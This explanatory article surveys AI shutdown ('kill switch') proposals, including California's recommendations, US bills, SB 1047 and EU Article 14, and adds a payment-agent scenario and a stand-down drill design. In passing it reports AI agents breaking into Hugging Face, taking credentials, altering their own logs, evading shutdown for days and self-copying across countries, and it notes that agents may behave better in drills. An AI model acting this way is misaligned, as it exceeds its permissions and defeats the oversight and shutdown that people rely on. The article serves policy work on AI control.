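California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not itself require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting report proposes letting state officials order a halt to a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The halt order would take effect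 at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more incidents would count as critical. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the current law's bar for such incidents as high, and Newsom asked in his order how to include loss-of-control incidents such as the summer's break-ins.

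OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day reporting deadline, which is also the limit in the House bill, would have given it until 4 August to tell the government, while a 48-hour deadline would have given it until 22 July. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, so neither deadline would have helped officials stop the attack. With the 48-hour deadline, outside help could have arrived while OpenAI was still looking for the last running version of its research model, which it found on 29 July.

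The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

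Congress could still block part of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws.

### SB 1047 and Article 14

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed a similar duty. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions if the developer controlled them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the condition about control after open-source developers objected that they could not switch off other people's copies.

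SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run a model. Lieu's bill has no such requirement, although a cloud company may be the only one able to shut down a model running on hardware its developer doesn't control.

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million test in the House bill. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from country to country in Palisade's demonstration, is so small that it probably cost far less than $100 million to train.

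Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement matters most for machinery and industrial plant. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, not their abilities, so even a very capable agent that handles a firm's email may fall outside the article.

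The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Text | Who could order a stop | What someone must be able to stop | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill | Homeland Security, or the company itself | A covered company's running models | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
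| Senate bill | The company | Advanced models sold in the US | Fast-track request failed on 16 September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State officials, subject to court review | Large developers' models | Legislation drafted by 23 November 2026 |
| SB 1047 | The developer or cluster operator | Training and models under the developer's control, and customers' use of large clusters | Vetoed in 2024 |
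| Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### A payment agent that has already sent an instruction

These texts deal mainly with stopping the AI system, but some actions it has started may continue after it stops. Suppose a firm's agent pays suppliers. At 10:00 it orders a $48,000 payment to the wrong account, which the bank will make at 10:30. The agent has also set up a weekly payment to that account and left six more instructions in a queue on the firm's server. A separate program sends the queue to the bank every 15 minutes.

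At 10:05 a clerk notices and ends the agent's *process*, the program running on the server. The agent stops, but the six instructions still go out at 10:15 and the $48,000 at 10:30. The agent may also start again, because administrators often set important programs to restart after a crash. The table shows what each possible response would achieve by itself.

| Response at 10:05 | The agent | Six queued payments | The $48,000 | Weekly payment |
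| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End the agent's process | Stops, but may restart | Go out | Goes out | Continues |
| Cancel the credentials that the agent and the queue use | Keeps running, but can't use the bank | Bank refuses them | Goes out | Continues |
| Disconnect the server from the network | Can't reach the bank | Wait in the queue | Goes out | Continues |
| Switch off the server | Stops | Wait until the server restarts | Goes out | Continues |
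| Cancel the two payments at the bank | Keeps running | Go out | Stopped, if the bank acts before 10:30 | Stopped |

In guidance from August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets out levels of network restriction and compute isolation for cases where stopping an agent's own process may not be enough. In this example, disconnecting the server is a good first step because it also holds back the queue, but the firm still has to telephone the bank.

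Staff need their own login to cancel the agent's credentials, because cancelling a shared one would lock them out of the account too. They also need the agent's records to know what to cancel, so wiping the server straight away would be a mistake. The House bill's requirement to preserve records would help here.

Resuming work is also risky. An agent might mark an invoice as paid only after the bank confirms the payment. If the clerk stops the agent after it sends the payment instruction but before the bank confirms, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a new instance of the agent or a colleague may pay it again. Someone should compare the firm's records with the bank's before any payments restart.

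With an instant payment, the money would have gone at 10:00, and even a perfect off switch used at 10:05 would be too late. The firm could instead have the bank hold every payment to a new account for an hour. Staff would then have until 11:00 to cancel the payment, but payments to new suppliers would be slightly slower.

### A stand-down drill

California's recommendation that developers demonstrate a shutdown could achieve very little if officials accept a prepared demonstration on one model. A more demanding test would be a *stand-down drill*, in which the company orders a whole group of working agents to stop and outside examiners check what is still running.

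Suppose 200 agents do practice work with dummy accounts. The examiners secretly start five more under an old account and have several agents schedule jobs and payments. Staff know a drill will take place that month, but not the day or the number of agents.

The company sets the time limit beforehand, based on how soon such agents could do serious harm or establish themselves elsewhere. The company passes if all 205 agents stop within that limit, staff have cancelled the scheduled jobs and payments, and nothing restarts over the following day. Any essential service that depends on the agents must keep working on its backup. The examiners should rely on network traffic, cloud bills and the dummy bank's records, since agents can alter their own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

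Leaving one agent running would mean failing the drill. Stopping 204 out of 205 agents (99.5 per cent) would not be enough, because the remaining agent could hold credentials or start others. OpenAI would have failed such a drill in July 2026, because it began stopping its agents on 19 July but did not find the last running version of its research model until 29 July.

Passing a drill would provide only limited reassurance. A switch that fails one time in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten independent drills in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), and ten quarterly drills would take two and a half years. Agents may also behave better in a drill than in a real emergency. The drill mainly tests whether the company knows what it is running and has the tools to stop it. It is still worth doing, because OpenAI had trouble with both.

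Security companies also advertise products as kill switches for AI agents. Buyers should treat this as a marketing claim until they have tried the product in a drill on their own systems. For example, a product that sits between an agent and its tools can block the requests that pass through it, but not those the agent sends through another connection. It also can't recall a payment the agent has already made.

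### Objections to a mandatory switch

Shutting down a model also shuts down whatever customers have built on it. Paul told the Senate that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Supporters reply that the government can already cause such disruption. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade measure that gave them no option between doing nothing and causing a shutdown with worldwide effects.

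The milder options in his bill are a good answer, particularly slowing a model down. The hypothetical cloud agent needed 40 minutes to establish itself elsewhere. At a tenth of the speed it would have needed 400 minutes, enough time for the unprepared firm, which needed 140 minutes to stop it. This assumes that the agent can work only as fast as the model answers and that the developer slows the model early. The developer might have to slow it for every customer, but most would prefer a slow service to none. The bill only tells the department to consider the milder options, and Congress would do better to require them.

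Governments could also misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems. For example, an administration might use it against a company that had criticised the president.

The House bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a federal court, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and the Secretary has five days to answer, so a mistaken order could last a week before the department had to respond. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. California's version protects companies better because it expressly provides for a temporary injunction and the least restrictive measure. Kennedy's bill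 avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the developer, but the developer may have commercial reasons to delay.

Outsiders could also misuse a switch. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security tool, and anyone who gained similar access to a shutdown system could take down a service that millions of people use. The House bill reduces this risk because it creates no central switch that an intruder could take over in a single break-in.

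Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and then stop competing to do better. That can happen with any minimum standard, but competition had not produced even this minimum by July 2026, when OpenAI had no tool to find and halt every test of a given type. His worry would apply much more to an untested switch than to one that has to pass regular drills.

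His doubt that officials could use the law in time is better founded. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access within a day of the first leak at Hugging Face. Over that weekend, officials would have had to learn of the attack, work out whose agents were responsible and consult two other parts of the government. An official order is more likely to be useful against a developer that knows about the problem and won't act. In faster incidents, the law would help by requiring developers to build a switch, which their own staff could use without waiting for anyone.

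None of these bills would give anyone control over open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Lieu replies in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed models are "already doing" unauthorised hacks. This is a strong reply for the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models and can stop them, but it will weaken if open models catch up. A duty on cloud companies, like the one in SB 1047, would cover open models on rented chips, and the Department of Homeland Security could consider open weights when it updates the bill's definitions. Strict rules for closed models alone might also encourage some customers to switch to open ones, including customers who don't want anyone to be able to shut their models down.
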